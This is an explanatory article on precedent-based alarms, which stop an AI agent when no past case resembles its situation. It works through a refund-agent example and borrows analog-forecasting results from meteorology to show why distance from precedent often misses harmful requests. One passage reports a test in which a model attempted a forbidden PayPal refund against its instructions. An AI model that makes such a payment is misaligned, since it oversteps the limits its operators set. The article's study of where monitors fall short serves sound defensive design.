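# Do Retrieved Historical Analogs Reliably Flag Novel Situations for AI Agents?

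## What a precedent-based alarm is and what it should catch

A precedent-based alarm is a safeguard for an AI agent, which is a program that uses an AI model to take actions as well as write text. The alarm compares the agent's current situation with a library of past cases, and if none is close, the agent stops or hands the matter to a person. For this to prevent harm, distance from past cases must reveal unfamiliar situations. Unfamiliar situations must also be where the agent goes wrong, which does not follow from the first condition.

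Suppose an online shop uses an agent to decide refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, and pays, refuses or asks a member of staff. The shop has kept 10,000 past requests. Amazon Web Services already sells agents that process refunds, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026).

*Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents* (Hatalis, Christou and Kondapalli, 2025) divides a past case into four parts: the problem, the solution, the outcome, and metadata such as the date. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI model behind most current agents.) The shop keeps these four parts for each request. The problem might be a pair of shoes that did not fit, the solution a $60 refund to the customer's card, and the outcome that nobody disputed the payment.

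### From a request to an alarm

The alarm runs before the agent acts, in six steps.

1. Describe the situation. Software gathers the message, the items, the price, the days since delivery and the payout account into one record.
2. Embed it. A model turns the record into an embedding, a list of numbers, in such a way that similar records get similar lists.
3. Retrieve the nearest past cases by comparing this list with the 10,000 stored ones.
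4. Compute the precedent distance, which is the distance to the nearest past case.
5. Compare that distance with a threshold.
6. Below the threshold, let the agent proceed. Above it, sound the alarm and stop.

For the distance, Hatalis and colleagues supply the usual ingredient, cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. With $E(q)$ for the embedding of the new request and $E(p)$ for that of a past one,

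$$\text{sim}(q,p)=\frac{E(q)\cdot E(p)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(p)\rVert}, \qquad \text{distance}=1-\text{sim}(q,p).$$

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the new request has the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and its nearest past case has (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, so the similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and the precedent distance is 0.04. With a threshold of 0.15, the agent proceeds. If the nearest past case were (0, 1) instead, the similarity would be 0.6, the distance 0.40, and the alarm would sound.

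A single neighbor can be a fluke, such as a mislabeled record, so designers often use several. If the five nearest cases lie at distances of 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.07 and 0.09, the precedent distance is 0.04 using the nearest case, 0.09 using the fifth nearest, and 0.06 using the average of all five. Because these values differ, each version needs its own threshold.

An agent that already consults past cases has most of what this alarm needs. In the scheme of Hatalis and colleagues, retrieval returns every past case whose similarity to the current one reaches a set minimum. With that minimum at 0.85, the alarm goes off when retrieval returns no cases.

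What a distance means depends on the library's coverage and its effective dimension. Coverage is the range of problems that the library's cases can help solve. A library of 10,000 shoe returns covers shoe returns well but is no help with a canceled magazine subscription. Effective dimension is the number of independent ways in which situations vary. It is usually smaller than the length of the embedding because many features change together, such as the price of an item and the size of its refund.

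### Where the idea comes from

Weather forecasters got there long before computers. Until the First World War they worked largely from memory of similar past weather patterns, as Cecconi, Cencini and colleagues (2012), in *The prediction of future from the past*, recount. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz later put the practice into mathematical form as the method of analogues. A forecaster takes the present state of the atmosphere, searches the record for a past state within some small distance of it, and uses whatever followed that past state as the forecast. The past state is the analog and the record is the catalog. Platzer, Yiou and colleagues (2021), in *Probability distributions for analog-to-target distances*, rank the analogs by their distance from the present state, and the smallest of those distances is exactly the precedent distance of the refund alarm. (Lorenz's own search turned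 up "numerous mediocre analogues but no truly good ones", a warning about how large a library has to be.)

The other tradition is case-based reasoning, a branch of AI with roots in Roger Schank's work on human memory in the early 1980s. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, describe it as a cycle of four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise, and retain. The refund agent retrieves the most similar past request and reuses that decision, adapted to the new order. In the revise step, a supervisor checks the decision or it is tried in practice, and someone repairs it if it was wrong. The agent then retains the useful part of the experience, including any failure, as a new case, so the library grows with use.

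In one of Aamodt and Plaza's examples, a drilling engineer who has lived through two blowouts sees a combination of measurements that matches one of them, and the match is the warning. An alarm based only on distance from precedent would miss this danger, because it can only flag situations unlike any in the library. If the library also records outcomes, it can support a second alarm for situations that resemble ones that ended badly.

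Both traditions rely on a principle that Cecconi and colleagues quote from the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, "from like antecedents follow like consequents." The alarm works only if situations unlike past ones also tend to turn out badly, which does not follow from Maxwell's principle. A forecaster who has only a catalog of past cases cannot make a prediction without an analog, but a language-model agent gets most of its ability from training on other material and may handle a request well even if it resembles nothing in the shop's files.

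### Novel is one thing, harmful another

A request is novel, or out-of-distribution, if it comes from a kind of situation that the process behind the library did not produce. A failure is a wrong or harmful outcome of the agent's action, whether or not the situation was novel. Novelty depends only on the request and the library, so if the shop installs a better model, some failures disappear but every novel request stays novel. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) makes this distinction for image classifiers. It defines a model's scope as the set of inputs on which the model is correct, so a different network has a different scope even if it was trained on the same data.

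Requests can thus be familiar or novel, and harmless or harmful to grant. The table gives an example of each combination, with invented counts for a batch of 1,000 requests. It assumes the alarm sounds for 80 percent of novel requests and 10 percent of familiar ones, whether or not granting them would be harmful.

| Kind of request | Example | Requests | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, harmless | Shoes that do not fit; refund to the card that paid for them | 920 | 92 |
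| Familiar, harmful | The same shoes and the same message, but the refund goes to a different account | 30 | 3 |
| Novel, harmless | The shop's first request in Welsh, for an ordinary return that the agent handles correctly | 40 | 32 |
| Novel, harmful | A canceled concert, the week after the shop began selling tickets; the promoter has already repaid the customer and the agent pays again | 10 | 8 |

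The changed payout account is the case to worry about, because every other field in the record matches hundreds of honest returns. Unless the designer gives that field special weight, the embedding barely changes. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a very similar case. In the test script, a customer who paid by credit card returned a whole order and asked for the refund to go to a PayPal account. The shop allowed refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card on file. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, had that rule in its instructions but still tried to make the PayPal refund.

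Kamath and colleagues stopped the payment with a written rule that compared the payout method with the one on the order. Such a rule works far better for this job than any measure of distance from past cases. But somebody has to think of the rule in advance, and nobody at the shop had written one about promoters who repay ticket holders directly. A precedent-based alarm should catch harm that nobody foresaw, which is the strongest reason to want one.

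In a shop with 10,000 past requests, someone has probably tried to divert a refund before. If no one had, the request would be novel as well as harmful, and the alarm would have missed a request that was both.

The boundary of novelty is blurry. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test photographs step by step, a network's accuracy fell from 94 percent to 80, then 55, then 38. At the 80 percent step, the photographs were already visibly unlike the training data. Whether to call them novel is a matter of choice, unlike whether the network got them right. An input can also be far from the training data without being novel. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that an outlier may just be a rare draw from the usual distribution, such as the one customer a year who returns a grand piano.

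### Scoring the alarm, twice

The true positive rate is the share of target situations that set off the alarm. The false positive rate is the share of all other situations that set it off. Both rates depend on which situations count as targets.

When the batch in the table is scored with novelty as the target, the alarm sounded for 40 of the 50 novel requests, a true positive rate of 80 percent, and for 95 of the 950 familiar ones, a false positive rate of 10 percent. The same alarms at the same threshold score worse when the target is failure. Assuming the agent would have granted all 1,000 requests, the failures are the 40 harmful ones. The alarm sounded for 11 of these, or 27.5 percent, and for 124 of the 960 harmless requests, or 13 percent.

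Nor does the example assume that novelty is safe. A novel request in this batch is about six times as likely to go wrong as a familiar one (20 percent against 3). But familiar requests are so much more common that they account for three quarters of the failures. If $\pi$ is the share of failures that are novel, and the alarm is blind to harm within each kind of request, then

$$P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{failure})=\text{TPR}\cdot\pi+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi),$$

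where both rates are those for novelty. Here that is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.275. A perfect novelty detector, with rates of 1 and 0, would catch $\pi$ of the failures, which is 25 percent. That is slightly *worse* than the imperfect alarm, whose false alarms happen to stop three bad refunds.

These rates change with the threshold, so researchers judge the distance itself by its AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen target case scores higher than a randomly chosen other case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two novel requests have precedent distances of 0.30 and 0.12, and three familiar ones have 0.04, 0.08 and 0.15. The novel request has the larger distance in five of the six pairs of one novel and one familiar request, so the AUROC for novelty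 is 5/6, or about 0.83. Now suppose the requests at 0.30 and 0.04 (the diverted refund) are the ones that go wrong. The failed request has the larger distance in only three of the six pairs of one failed and one successful request, so the AUROC for failure is 0.5.

Distance scores can also be poor at detecting novelty. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a distance score could identify dogs as novel. The AUROC was 0.537, where chance is 0.5, because the network had never needed to learn the features that separate dogs from cats.

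### Why the two scores come apart

The alarm rests on a hope common in robotics, that unfamiliar situations could point to possible failures. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) gives this as the reason for flagging out-of-distribution situations. Guérin and colleagues tested the idea on image classifiers by using the known labels to simulate a perfect novelty detector, across 27 test sets and two types of network. Even when the novel inputs all came from new classes, where any answer the network gives is wrong, the detector missed more than 7 percent of all errors in most cases. It missed more when the novelty came from altered images. Those networks are old now, but better novelty detection cannot remove these misses, because they are errors on familiar inputs. The share of errors missed also grows when novel inputs are rarer, since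 more of the errors are then on familiar inputs.

A precedent distance of zero is no guarantee either. One of their networks misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it had trained on.

An agent can succeed in a situation on one attempt and fail in the same situation on the next, a difficulty that a classifier with fixed outputs does not have. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) ran agents four times on each of 114 simulated retail tasks. With a standard setup, Kimi K2.5 succeeded in 57.5 percent of runs, but it succeeded in all four runs on only 24.6 percent of the tasks. These figures imply that at least 50 of the 114 tasks had both successful and failed runs. A distance computed from the task is the same in all four runs, so it cannot separate the successful runs from the failed ones.

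Distance may still help predict failure, but a good score on detecting novelty is weak evidence of a good score on detecting harm. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several recent studies in which methods tuned to detect novelty generally did poorly at detecting failures.

### The claim under test

To make the claim that the alarm works falsifiable, the shop should first fix the library, the embedding and the threshold, then run the alarm on later requests that were not used to choose them. The claim about novelty is that novel requests lie farther from precedent than familiar ones, including kinds of novelty nobody considered when setting the threshold. The claim about failure is that requests the agent gets wrong lie farther from precedent than those it gets right. An AUROC near 0.5 for either novelty or failure refutes the corresponding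 claim, regardless of the other score.

The alarm in the table stops 11 of the 40 bad refunds, while an alarm that sounded at random for 135 of the 1,000 requests would stop about 5. But an alarm can beat chance and still stop too few bad refunds to be worth the staff time, so the shop also needs to write down the number it requires before the test. Suppose it required the alarm to catch 80 percent of novel requests, with a false positive rate of no more than 10 percent, and at least half of all failures. The alarm in the table would just meet the standard for novelty and fall well short of the standard for failure.

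## Estimate how many past cases are needed for close matches

An alarm that sounds when no past case is close is useful only if ordinary situations usually have a close match. That depends on how many cases the library holds and, far more, on how many independent ways situations can differ. Meteorologists learned this when they searched for close matches and failed.

### The search for two matching days

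In 1969 Lorenz tried to measure how predictable the atmosphere is. As Platzer and colleagues describe it, he planned to find past states that were nearly the same and see how fast they drifted apart. Each state consisted of the heights at which air pressure reaches 200, 500 and 850 hectopascals, at about 1,000 points over the Northern Hemisphere. Five years of twice-daily values gave about 3,650 states. Because winter and summer weather behave differently, each state could be fairly compared only with others from the same time of year, which left far fewer candidates.

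Cecconi and colleagues report that Lorenz found only mediocre analogs and thought it likely that the recorded history of the atmosphere contained no good ones. The mediocre analogs also spoiled the measurement, because loosely similar states tend to drift apart more slowly than nearly identical ones.

In 1994 the meteorologist Huug van den Dool estimated that a forecaster would need about $10^{30}$ years of records to find two maps of the whole hemisphere that match to within observational error, as Popovich (2026) recounts in *Contraction versus Recurrence*. The universe is about $1.4 \times 10^{10}$ years old. Forecasting El Niño from past cases is a smaller problem, but the main difficulty is still the lack of close enough analogs, according to *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren’t the Key to Predicting the Current Case*, an article on the US government's climate.gov site.

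### Why the requirement explodes

The arithmetic behind such numbers is short. Suppose situations vary in $D$ independent ways, and two situations picked at random agree closely in any one of them with probability $\alpha$. They agree in all $D$ with probability $\alpha^D$. A library of $L$ independent cases then has no match for a new situation with probability $(1-\alpha^D)^L$. For a 95 percent chance of at least one match, this must be no more than 0.05, which gives

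$$L \;\geq\; \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha^D)} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{\alpha^D}.$$

The 3 comes from $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$, and the denominator simplifies because $\ln(1-x) \approx -x$ when $x$ is small.

For the online shop with its refund agent, suppose the designer sorts prices into ten equally common bands and counts two requests as agreeing on price if they fall in the same band. Then $\alpha$ is 0.1. If price, days since delivery and type of item all work this way and vary independently, $D$ is 3 and the shop needs about 3,000 past requests. With 30 such features it needs about $3 \times 10^{30}$. (The resemblance to Van den Dool's figure is a coincidence. That one counts years, and it depends on how accurately instruments measure the atmosphere.)

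The shop's 10,000 past requests are plenty for finding matches on three features. With four features, a new request has a 63 percent chance of a match. With five, the chance is about 10 percent, and with six, about 1 percent.

Loosening the definition of a match until 10,000 cases are enough would produce matches that are hard to call close. With 30 features, $\alpha$ would have to be about 0.76, which means that two requests picked at random would count as agreeing on any given feature about three times out of four.

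In *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a book on short-term climate prediction, Van den Dool suggests that with about 50 years of data, analogs can deal very well with about three effective degrees of freedom. This is roughly consistent with the formula, if "very well" allows fairly loose matches. Assuming one independent case per year, the formula gives an $\alpha$ of about 0.39 for 50 cases and three dimensions. For quantities that follow a bell curve, that means the two cases agree to within about 0.7 standard deviations on each quantity.

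These estimates count *independent* cases, and a library usually has fewer of those than it has records. Platzer and colleagues had about 40,000 hourly wind maps of the sea off Brittany, but they estimated that only 1,500 to 3,000 were independent, because wind changes little from one hour to the next. The shop has the same problem if 2,000 of its 10,000 requests came from one faulty batch of boots. Those records help a lot with the next pair of faulty boots, but for any other request they add little more than a single case would.

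### How long a situation takes to come round again

Another way to look at the requirement is as a waiting time. In 1890 the mathematician Henri Poincaré proved that a deterministic system with a limited range of states will, from almost any starting point, eventually come back as close to it as anyone likes. So a good analog always turns up in the end. Kac's lemma, a result of the mathematician Mark Kac, gives the average wait:

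$$\text{average recurrence time} = \frac{1}{\text{probability of the region}},$$

where the region is the set of states close enough to count as a match. If one refund request in 500 is for a musical instrument, the average gap between two such requests is 500 requests.

The average wait for a close match grows quickly with the number of dimensions. A region that spans a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the range in each of $D$ directions has a probability of roughly $\varepsilon^D$, so the average wait is roughly $\varepsilon^{-D}$ cases. In *Forecasting in Light of Big Data*, Hosni and Vulpiani (2017) give the example of 5 percent precision in more than ten dimensions. Even in exactly ten, the average wait is $20^{10}$, or about $10^{13}$ cases, which would take a shop with 1,000 requests a day about 28 million years.

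Cecconi and colleagues point out that the same waits occur without chaos, in a chain of oscillators that swing with perfect regularity, as long as their frequencies are incommensurate. But the lemma assumes that the system's long-run probabilities stay fixed. When the shop starts selling concert tickets, it gets requests of a kind that previously had probability zero, and no record from before the change, however long, would contain a precedent for them.

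Waits also vary widely around the average. Even if cases arrive independently and the average wait is 1,000, one wait in twenty is longer than 3,000 and one in twenty is shorter than about 50. The library formula has a 3 in it because a library only as long as the average wait has just a 63 percent chance of containing a match. In 1998 Catherine Nicolis showed that the spread of recurrence times can be very large compared with their mean, and that their statistics differ strongly from one part of a system's range to another, so states that recur rarely need a much larger library. No single $L$ is therefore enough for the whole shop, since the same 10,000 requests can be ample for shoes but far too few for furniture.

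Long waits are the cost of looking things up, and someone with a good model of how the system changes can avoid them. Popovich proves a theorem that compares the two costs for a deterministic system observed through one measurement. Waiting for an analog within $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-d}$ observations, where $d$ is the dimension of the set of states that the system visits. The alternative is a state estimator such as a Kalman filter, which predicts the next reading, compares it with the actual one and corrects itself. Its error shrinks by a constant factor at each step, so the number of steps it takes is only

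$$N(\varepsilon)=\frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{2\,|\log\rho|},$$

where $\rho$, a number below 1, measures how slowly the error dies away.

Popovich tried both on a simple three-variable weather model, also by Lorenz. The average wait for an analog was 222 steps at a tolerance of 0.2 standard deviations and 1,636 steps at 0.05. The estimator took 49 steps to settle to within 1 percent and 107 to settle to within one part in a million. At a tolerance of one in a million, Popovich extrapolates the wait for an analog to be $2 \times 10^{12}$ steps, which could be off by a lot. Halving the tolerance made the measured wait about 2.7 times as long, whereas the theory implies about 4.1 times for this system. Popovich also acknowledges that the two tolerances measure different things, since one is a distance between states and the other is an error in the strength of the estimator's corrections. Still,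 as the tolerance shrinks, the wait for an analog grows as a power law and the estimator's settling time grows only logarithmically, so the estimator is much faster at tight tolerances under any reasonable accounting.

The theorem rests on three assumptions. First, the system must keep revisiting its states in stable proportions, and those states must have a finite dimension. Second, the single measurement and enough of its past values must determine the whole hidden state. Third, the motion must be close enough to linear, at least locally, for the estimator to converge. A random process fails these conditions, and so do refund requests, since nothing about the last customer determines what the next one will ask for. A pump or a robot's joint might meet them. The lesson for agents in general is fairly modest. If a situation has no precedent, nobody can look up the answer, but someone with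 a good model may still be able to work it out.

### How far away the nearest case will be

A designer with a fixed library has the reverse problem. The library is as large as it is, and the designer wants to know what precedent distance to expect from it. Platzer and colleagues derived the whole probability distribution. For a situation where the local dimension is $d$, the distance $r_k$ to its $k$-th nearest case among $L$ has

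$$\text{mean} \approx \left(\frac{k}{L}\right)^{1/d}, \qquad \frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\text{mean}} \approx \frac{1}{d\sqrt{k}}.$$

Distances are scaled so that a radius of 1 covers roughly the whole library. With 10,000 cases, the nearest one is at a distance of about 0.05 if $d$ is 3 and about 0.74 if $d$ is 30, so in 30 dimensions the best match is nearly three quarters as far away as the worst.

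The distance to the nearest case, $r_1$, also has a simple distribution, $P(r_1 > r) = e^{-L r^d}$. Setting this probability to 0.05 gives $L = 3/r^d$, which is the earlier formula for library size with the distance $r$ in place of $\alpha$. The table applies these formulas to a library of 10,000 independent cases.

| Effective dimension | Typical distance to the nearest case | Range for 90 percent of ordinary situations | Factor by which the library must grow to halve the distance |
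|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.07 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.30 to 0.44 | 1,024 |
| 16 | 0.56 | 0.47 to 0.60 | 65,536 |
| 30 | 0.74 | 0.67 to 0.76 | about 1.1 billion |

The last column is $2^d$, which follows from the formula for the mean. In three dimensions, the shop could halve the mean distance to the nearest case by collecting 80,000 requests, which is conceivable. In 30 dimensions, doubling the library shortens that distance by only 2 percent.

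Using several neighbors instead of one matters less in high dimensions, where many cases lie at nearly the same distance. By the same formula, the fifth-nearest case is about 70 percent farther away than the nearest in three dimensions, but only about 6 percent farther in 30.

These formulas require a true distance, and Platzer and colleagues warn that they do not cover similarity measures such as correlation. The refund alarm uses one minus the cosine, which isn't a true distance either. But for embeddings of length 1, it is exactly half the square of the straight-line distance, so the designer can convert. The request that had a cosine distance of 0.04 from its nearest precedent was at a straight-line distance of about 0.28. Because of the square, halving a cosine distance takes $2^{d/2}$ times as many cases instead of $2^d$, but this difference comes only from the change in units.

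Platzer and colleagues checked the theory by drawing 600 separate libraries at each of three sizes from Lorenz's three-variable model, and the distances followed the predicted distribution at all three. With the real wind maps, where the library was small and the dimension much higher, the mean still fit well but the distances varied less than the theory predicts. The nearest map was also closer, relative to the farthest one, than the table suggests. The ratio of the two distances rarely exceeded 0.3, probably because a few extreme maps are far from all the others. The derivation assumes a large library in which the nearest cases are very close, and the entries for 30 dimensions fit that assumption poorly, so they are only rough estimates.

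### Effective dimension and how to estimate it

All these formulas use the effective dimension, not the length of the embedding. For example, recording each price in euros as well as dollars would make each record longer without making close matches rarer. *The Effective Number of Spatial Degrees of Freedom of a Time-Varying Field* (Bretherton, Widmann and colleagues, 1999) defines the equivalent quantity for weather maps as the number of independently varying spatial patterns. The paper also compares this quantity to the effective sample size of a time series whose successive values are similar. Correcting for that similarity reduced the 40,000 wind maps to an effective 3,000 or fewer.

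Cecconi and colleagues simulated two versions of a toy model of the atmosphere, one with 20 variables and one with 21. With the settings they used, the 21-variable version had an effective dimension of only 3.1, while the 20-variable version had 6.6. For the 21-variable version, 100 past states were enough to find a match within 1 percent of the largest possible distance, but ten million were too few for the 20-variable one. Effective dimension can also be far below the number of variables in real data. Each wind map consists of two wind components at 8,190 points, or 16,380 numbers, yet the maps' effective dimension averages about 16.

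The effective dimension also depends on how close a match the designer wants. In another simulation by Cecconi and colleagues, 5 large, slow variables drove 50 small, fast ones. The dimension was about 10 for very close matches but only about 3 for looser ones, because the small variables stopped mattering at the coarser scale. They say this is why tide tables work. Although the sea is turbulent, tides have an effective dimension of between 3 and 4 at the scale a harbor master cares about, and people were predicting them from past records in the first half of the nineteenth century. For an alarm, the relevant dimension is the one at distances near the threshold.

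A designer can estimate it from the library by looking at how quickly distances grow from one neighbor to the next. Since $r_k$ grows as $k^{1/d}$, going from the 10th neighbor to the 40th multiplies the distance by $4^{1/d}$. If those neighbors lie at 0.30 and 0.48, the ratio is 1.6 and $d = \ln 4/\ln 1.6$, or about 3. If they lie at 0.700 and 0.733, $d$ is about 30. A standard estimator uses all $K$ nearest neighbors instead of two:

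$$\hat d = \left[\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\ln\frac{r_K}{r_k}\right]^{-1}.$$

The designer computes this for each stored case and averages the results. Platzer and colleagues used a similar estimator with $K = 40$ on the wind maps. For each map, they ignored any others within a day and a half of it, since otherwise its nearest neighbor would be the map from an hour before. The shop should likewise leave out repeat messages about the same order.

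Small libraries limit what such an estimate can show. Popovich applies a published ceiling under which an estimate from $N$ cases is believable only up to $2\log_{10}N$, which is 8 for the shop. When Popovich ran a fixed procedure on pure random noise, which has no low dimension to find, it returned about 8 whether it had 1,000 points or 16,000. Cecconi and colleagues cite another rule, which requires about $42^D$ cases for a dimension of $D$, so 10,000 cases cannot reliably establish even a dimension of 3. The wind maps' estimate of 16 is far above the ceiling for 3,000 independent cases, which is about 7. The ceiling is for a somewhat different estimator, but both estimators are less reliable when close neighbors are scarce, so the 16 is best read as showing only that the dimension is high.

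A cruder check avoids most of this. The designer measures the median precedent distance of some recent requests using a random quarter of the library, then again using the full library. If the effective dimension is 3, the median should fall by about 37 percent. If it is 30, the median will fall by less than 5 percent, and collecting another 30,000 requests would lower it by a similarly small amount.

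### Ordinary distances and unusual ones

Lorenz's maps all showed ordinary Northern Hemisphere weather, but none had a truly good precedent. An alarm that treated the lack of a close match as a sign of novelty would have sounded for every map. The same would happen in the shop if its requests varied in 30 independent ways and the designer set the threshold by deciding how close a match ought to be. At a threshold of 0.3, the chance that an ordinary request has any past case within range is about two in a trillion, so the alarm would sound for almost every request, whether novel or ordinary. A large precedent distance is therefore not evidence of novelty unless the designer knows how large the distances are for ordinary situations.

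The narrow ranges in the table are better news. In 30 dimensions the median ordinary request has its nearest case at 0.73. A request at 0.85 is only 17 percent farther out, but according to the formula an ordinary request would practically never be that far. In three dimensions, by contrast, about a third of ordinary requests lie more than 17 percent beyond the median. So an alarm can work without any close matches at all, provided that novel requests really do lie somewhat farther out than ordinary ones. (They may not, since in a long record a change in one important detail is easily drowned out.)

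However, the narrow range applies only to one situation or to situations with the same local dimension, and local dimension varies among real situations. Most of the wind maps had local dimensions between 7 and 19. In a library of 10,000 cases, the typical distance to the nearest case is therefore about 0.27 for the simplest maps and 0.62 for the most complicated. If refund requests vary as much, a novel simple request might be 0.45 from its nearest past case. That is much farther than for any ordinary simple request, but closer than for almost every ordinary complicated one. Any single threshold low enough to flag the novel request would also stop nearly all the ordinary complicated requests.

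## Learn from weather and climate research how to read analog distance

Forecasters never got the library of past weather that Lorenz would have needed, but some made analogs useful by not requiring a match across the whole hemisphere. Climate scientists also use analog distance to flag unprecedented weather and climates, and to do so they needed a way to tell how large a distance is normal for a given situation.

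### Getting by with a short record

In 1989 Van den Dool stopped requiring analogs to match across the whole hemisphere. To forecast the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure level above one point in West Virginia 12 hours ahead, Van den Dool compared only the weather within about 900 kilometers, since little from farther away can arrive in that time. In 3,000 winter forecasts, analogs from a 15-year library differed from the present state by 33 meters on average. A few percent of the pairs agreed to within observational error, a standard that takes $10^{30}$ years to meet for the whole hemisphere.

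Van den Dool also worked out how close an analog had to be to be useful, by comparing its forecasts with persistence, the forecast that nothing will change. An analog beat persistence if it differed from the present by about 40 meters or less, and nearly every case had one that close. Beyond that distance, a forecaster does better to ignore the analog. This comparison is a much better basis for a threshold than intuition about what counts as close.

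El Niño, the warming of the tropical Pacific that returns every few years, varies in fewer ways than the weather, but good observations of it cover only about 60 years. Ding, Newman and colleagues (2018), in *Skillful Climate Forecasts of the Tropical Indo-Pacific Ocean Using Model-Analogs*, got around this by taking their analogs from long climate-model runs. They described each state by two variables, sea surface temperature and sea surface height, as departures from normal across the tropical Indian and Pacific oceans. (Height shows roughly how much heat the water below holds.) They compared states only within the same calendar month, so each simulated year offered one candidate, and they measured distance as

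$$d^2=\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\left(\frac{x_{ij}}{s_i^{X}}-\frac{y_{ij}}{s_i^{Y}}\right)^2.$$

Here $x$ is the observed state, $y$ the simulated one, $i$ the variable and $j$ the location. Dividing by the standard deviations $s$ gives both variables equal weight. The 15 nearest states from each of four models made 60 analogs, and the forecast was the average of the simulated states that followed them.

When made six months ahead, these forecasts had correlations of up to 0.7 with observed temperatures in the central and eastern equatorial Pacific. Full forecasting systems built on the same four models did about equally well overall, though two of them did significantly worse than the analogs on the main El Niño index.

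The matches behind these forecasts were not close. Even where they were best, the average of the 15 analogs from any one model differed from the observed temperatures by about 0.4 standard deviations. Ding and colleagues put the effective dimension at around 10. In ten dimensions, the nearest of 500 independent cases lies at 54% of the distance that spans the library. But the forecasts depended only on the large, slow patterns, which the analogs matched fairly well. Matching on just the 10 to 20 leading patterns gave nearly the same skill.

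Most of the benefit of a longer library came from the first 500 years, and extending it to 3,800 years added little. Using five analogs instead of one helped more. The best number of analogs was between 10 and 20. Beyond that, each extra analog was so distant that it did more harm than good.

*Seamless seasonal to multi-annual predictions of temperature and Standardized Precipitation Index* (Acosta Navarro, Aranyossy and colleagues, 2025) used a far larger library of 10,579 simulated years from 19 models. For temperatures three months ahead, the leading European forecasting system generally did better than the analogs. For rainfall, the two were comparable from autumn to spring, and for one and two years ahead the analogs were competitive with a full prediction system. Some of the analogs' skill came from averaging 149 simulations, when the systems they were compared with had only 25. Matching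 sea temperatures over the whole planet worked better than matching only the Indian and Pacific oceans, so using a smaller region doesn't always improve the forecast.

### Constructed analogs

When no single past case is close, a forecaster can build one out of several. A constructed analog is a weighted sum of past states, with weights $w_k$ (some of them negative) that make

$$\Big\lVert \sum_k w_k\,a_k - x \Big\rVert$$

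as small as possible, where $x$ is the present state and $a_k$ are the past ones. The forecaster then applies the same weights to whatever followed each past state.

Van den Dool, Huang and Fan (2002), in *Skill of Monthly/Seasonal CPC Outlooks Based on Constructed Analogue*, based forecasts on a constructed analog of soil moisture at 102 places across the United States. One month ahead, the soil moisture forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with actual soil moisture. For seasonal temperature the correlation was 0.2 to 0.3 in many seasons, and for rainfall it was barely 0.1. All three forecasts used the same constructed analog, so the quality of the match was the same for each.

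Distance to a constructed analog, a weighted combination of past states, is useless for detecting novelty. The NOAA Climate Prediction Center's *CPC Constructed Analogue (CA) Statistical Model* says the combination comes "as close as desired" to the present. Van den Dool and colleagues had 66 weights to choose and only about 30 patterns to match, so they could fit practically any soil moisture map near-perfectly, including one unlike anything on record. Suppose the library holds two past states, (1, 0) and (0, 1), as departures from normal, and the present is (5, 5). Weights of 5 and 5 reproduce the present exactly, so the distance is zero, even though the present is about seven times as far from normal as either past state.

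The warning is in the weights. If a forecaster picks the smallest weights that reproduce the present, their squares add up to

$$\sum_k w_k^2=\frac{D^2}{n-1},$$

where $n$ is the number of past cases and $D$ is the present state's Mahalanobis distance from the average. (This distance counts each direction in units of its usual variation and allows for variables that move together.) Large weights therefore mean that the forecaster is extrapolating. This is a familiar danger in linear regression, and Tippett and DelSole showed in *Constructed Analogs and Linear Regression* that standard constructed analogs give exactly the forecasts of a linear regression. They also inherit its tendency to overfit when there are many predictors.

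### Whether a distant analog means a bad forecast

Platzer, Yiou and colleagues (2020), in *Using local dynamics to explain analog forecasting of chaotic systems*, derived how the error of an analog forecast depends on distance. If $x_0$ is the present state and $a_0$ its analog, and $x_t$ and $a_t$ are what they turn into after a time $t$, then

$$a_t-x_t\;\approx\;\delta\tilde\Phi^t+\nabla\Phi^t\cdot(a_0-x_0).$$

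The matrix $\nabla\Phi^t$ describes how much small differences grow or shrink, starting from this state. The term $\delta\tilde\Phi^t$ is the error that results when the analog evolved under slightly different rules, for example because it came from a simulated ocean.

An analog's distance therefore contributes to the error in proportion to how much differences grow locally. An analog at a distance of 0.1 gives an error of 0.2 in a calm region where differences double. An analog at a distance of 0.05 gives an error of 0.5 where differences grow tenfold. The rule-change term doesn't depend on distance, so even a perfect match can't remove it. In a test on Lorenz's three-variable model with one constant changed by 10 percent, the formula tracked the error of the 10th-nearest analog well. It failed partway through for the 100th-nearest, because that analog had drifted too far for a linear approximation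 to hold.

In real weather, analog distance seems to predict error fairly well. When researchers sorted pairs of similar weather maps by their initial difference and by how persistent the weather pattern was, the error depended only on the initial difference. Van den Dool's 40-meter figure is consistent with this.

The evidence on rare events is more limited. Ding and colleagues found that the peaks of the 1982–83 and 1997–98 El Niños, two of the strongest on record, had unusually poor analogs. But forecasts made six months ahead reproduced both events, and forecast skill tended to be higher during El Niño and La Niña than in neutral conditions. Those forecasts started from the state well before each peak, which may have had better analogs, so they don't cleanly test whether distance predicts error. They do show that rare kinds of events aren't always hard to forecast.

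### Disagreement among the analogs

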